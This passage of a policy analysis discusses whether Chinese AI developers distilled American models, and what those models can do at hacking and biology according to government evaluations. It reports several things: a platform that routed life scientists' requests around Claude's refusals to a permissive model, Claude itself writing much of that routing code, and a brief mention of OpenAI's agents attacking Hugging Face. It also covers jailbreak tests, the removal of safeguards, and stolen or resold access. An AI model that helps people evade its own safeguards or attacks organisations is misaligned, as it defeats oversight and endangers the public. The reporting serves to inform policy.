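Without such an experiment, people look for signs of copying in the finished models' results, and the signs are ambiguous. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a well-known set of graduate science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%. But on a private test, in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM scored 41.7% and Opus 60.7%. A model that had copied another model's answers on familiar subjects might show that pattern. So might a model whose developer had trained it hard for the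 public tests or put less effort into long programming tasks. CNAS makes the same point about Chinese models' results in science and abstract puzzles.

The steep fall in extracted reasoning that Anthropic reported in October could provide a rough natural experiment. If the Chinese companies' progress slowed noticeably over the following months, that would suggest they had depended on that reasoning. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the companies have saved earlier transcripts and can turn to other providers.

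### What the accused companies' models can do

A model can be dangerous whether or not it learned from Claude, and government testers have measured the danger much more directly than the learning. They have concentrated on hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two kinds of test. One gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards exploiting them. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

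| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to the most serious level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 is well behind the American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40% by the Wilson formula. The testers conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder.

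The table makes the American lead look bigger than it would be for an attacker. The testers switched off the classifiers around the American models to see what those models could do, but the public can't switch them off. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the test tasks. The tests didn't compare K3 with an American model whose safeguards were on, which is the comparison that matters to an attacker.

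Estimates of the lag depend on the model and the skill. In an April evaluation, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall. GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as well at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The results for K3 suggest that open-weight models had not repeated that jump as of July.

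Some of these models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model is weaker, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

CAISI separately tested GLM-5.2's willingness to comply. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose. Its refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what the work could do.

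In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI checked only whether the model answered and how detailed the answers were. It didn't check whether they were right, so the results don't measure the model's skill in biology. All these figures describe the model as released. CAISI calls them a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because users can remove its refusals.

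### Whether distillation brought the danger

The evaluations show that some capable models have weak safeguards, but not where their capabilities came from. Anthropic says its research found that distilling a frontier model can help another model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, but it hasn't given figures. The chemistry experiment supports the general idea, though the gain was much smaller when the training answers came from a different branch of chemistry.

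The reported campaigns mostly targeted programming, tool use and long tasks. If closeness to the training topic matters as much elsewhere as it did in chemistry, the campaigns should have improved the student models' hacking, which is close to ordinary programming, much more than their knowledge of weapons.

Kimi K3 is a partial counterexample, since its exploits fell well short of the American models'. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That would make sense if American safeguards blocked requests about exploits but allowed ordinary programming, because Kimi K3 would then have had few examples of exploits to learn from. But Moonshot may also have put less work into hacking than Anthropic and OpenAI did, which would produce the same scores.

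Zhipu is the clearest case of a company deliberately pursuing a dangerous skill. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises before the company released GLM-5.3. They first tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable, but its safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to another American company's best model, with Claude Opus 4.6 as a grader, because they judged the safeguards on those two to be weaker. Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but the researchers could still use other models. Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 might show what they gained, though Zhipu will have changed other things between versions.

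### How far the models have spread

Whatever these models learned, many people now use them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that the five most-used models in mid-July on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models, were all open-weight models from China. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic has accused all of these companies except Tencent. Fortune reports that in one week of July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter.

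The 57% figure isn't a share of all American AI use, because OpenRouter is one marketplace and many large companies buy directly from a provider. The figures also cover only hosted models, whose operators can at least see the requests. They leave out private downloads and copies modified to remove refusals, which matter most for laundering.

CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil that developer's open-weight model. Inkling shows that those others may include American developers. If Kimi K2.5 did learn from Claude or GPT, some of what it learned may have returned to the United States lawfully through Inkling, even though Thinking Machines never sent a request to either model. How much Inkling gained this way is unknown, and Thinking Machines could add its own safeguards.

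### Evidence of harm

The best-documented harm so far is to privacy, from the extraction itself. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations to Claude. Xiaomi's traffic alone contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of people. One request that DeepSeek passed on exposed live credentials for a Russian government database. The users had chosen one company's model and had no reason to think another company would receive what they typed.

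In most of the other misuse in Anthropic's report, spies, extortionists and fraudsters used Claude directly, through stolen keys, resellers and false accounts. One group of data thieves worked for about three weeks with a key stolen from a victim. These cases show that AI helps with real attacks, but the attackers used the safeguarded model and didn't need a copy. They also show that resold access is useful to people who would fail an identity check. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 transactions. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. Customers had used the service to make deepfake images of people without their consent.

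One case comes close to the consultation route. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, some of them linked to military institutions, access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Some of the work aimed to make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked the request that first drew the company's attention, but Claude later helped edit some of the research and wrote much of the code that routed requests around its own refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

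Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant any harm, and such research can also help with vaccines. It also doesn't say that the more permissive models had learned from a safeguarded one. But the case shows people dividing real work between a strict model and a permissive one, much as Russinovich and colleagues did in their experiments. In another case, a researcher studying a dangerous strain of bird flu used older, weaker Claude models that had lighter safeguards. Anthropic judged that those models gave mostly clerical help, so the safeguards on the stronger models had limited what the researcher could get.

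CNAS reports that China's security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and other accused companies, and that a Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. If some of DeepSeek's capabilities came from American models, the Chinese military now has access to some of those capabilities. But CNAS doesn't show that the system depends on anything DeepSeek distilled, or that an ordinary open-weight model would have served the unit less well.

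Open-weight models help defenders too. Hugging Face used them in July while responding to an attack by OpenAI's agents, The Decoder reports. UK AISI treats open-weight models' lag behind the frontier as time for defenders to prepare, and notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences.

None of these cases includes an attack or injury that has been traced to a skill one model gained from a safeguarded model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such a case would be very hard to recognise. A model run on an attacker's own computer leaves no records with any provider, and the victim sees only the attack. Investigators who seized the computer could probably identify the model, but they would still have to show that it had learned the skill from a safeguarded model and that the attacker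 couldn't have done the same with another model that was free to download.
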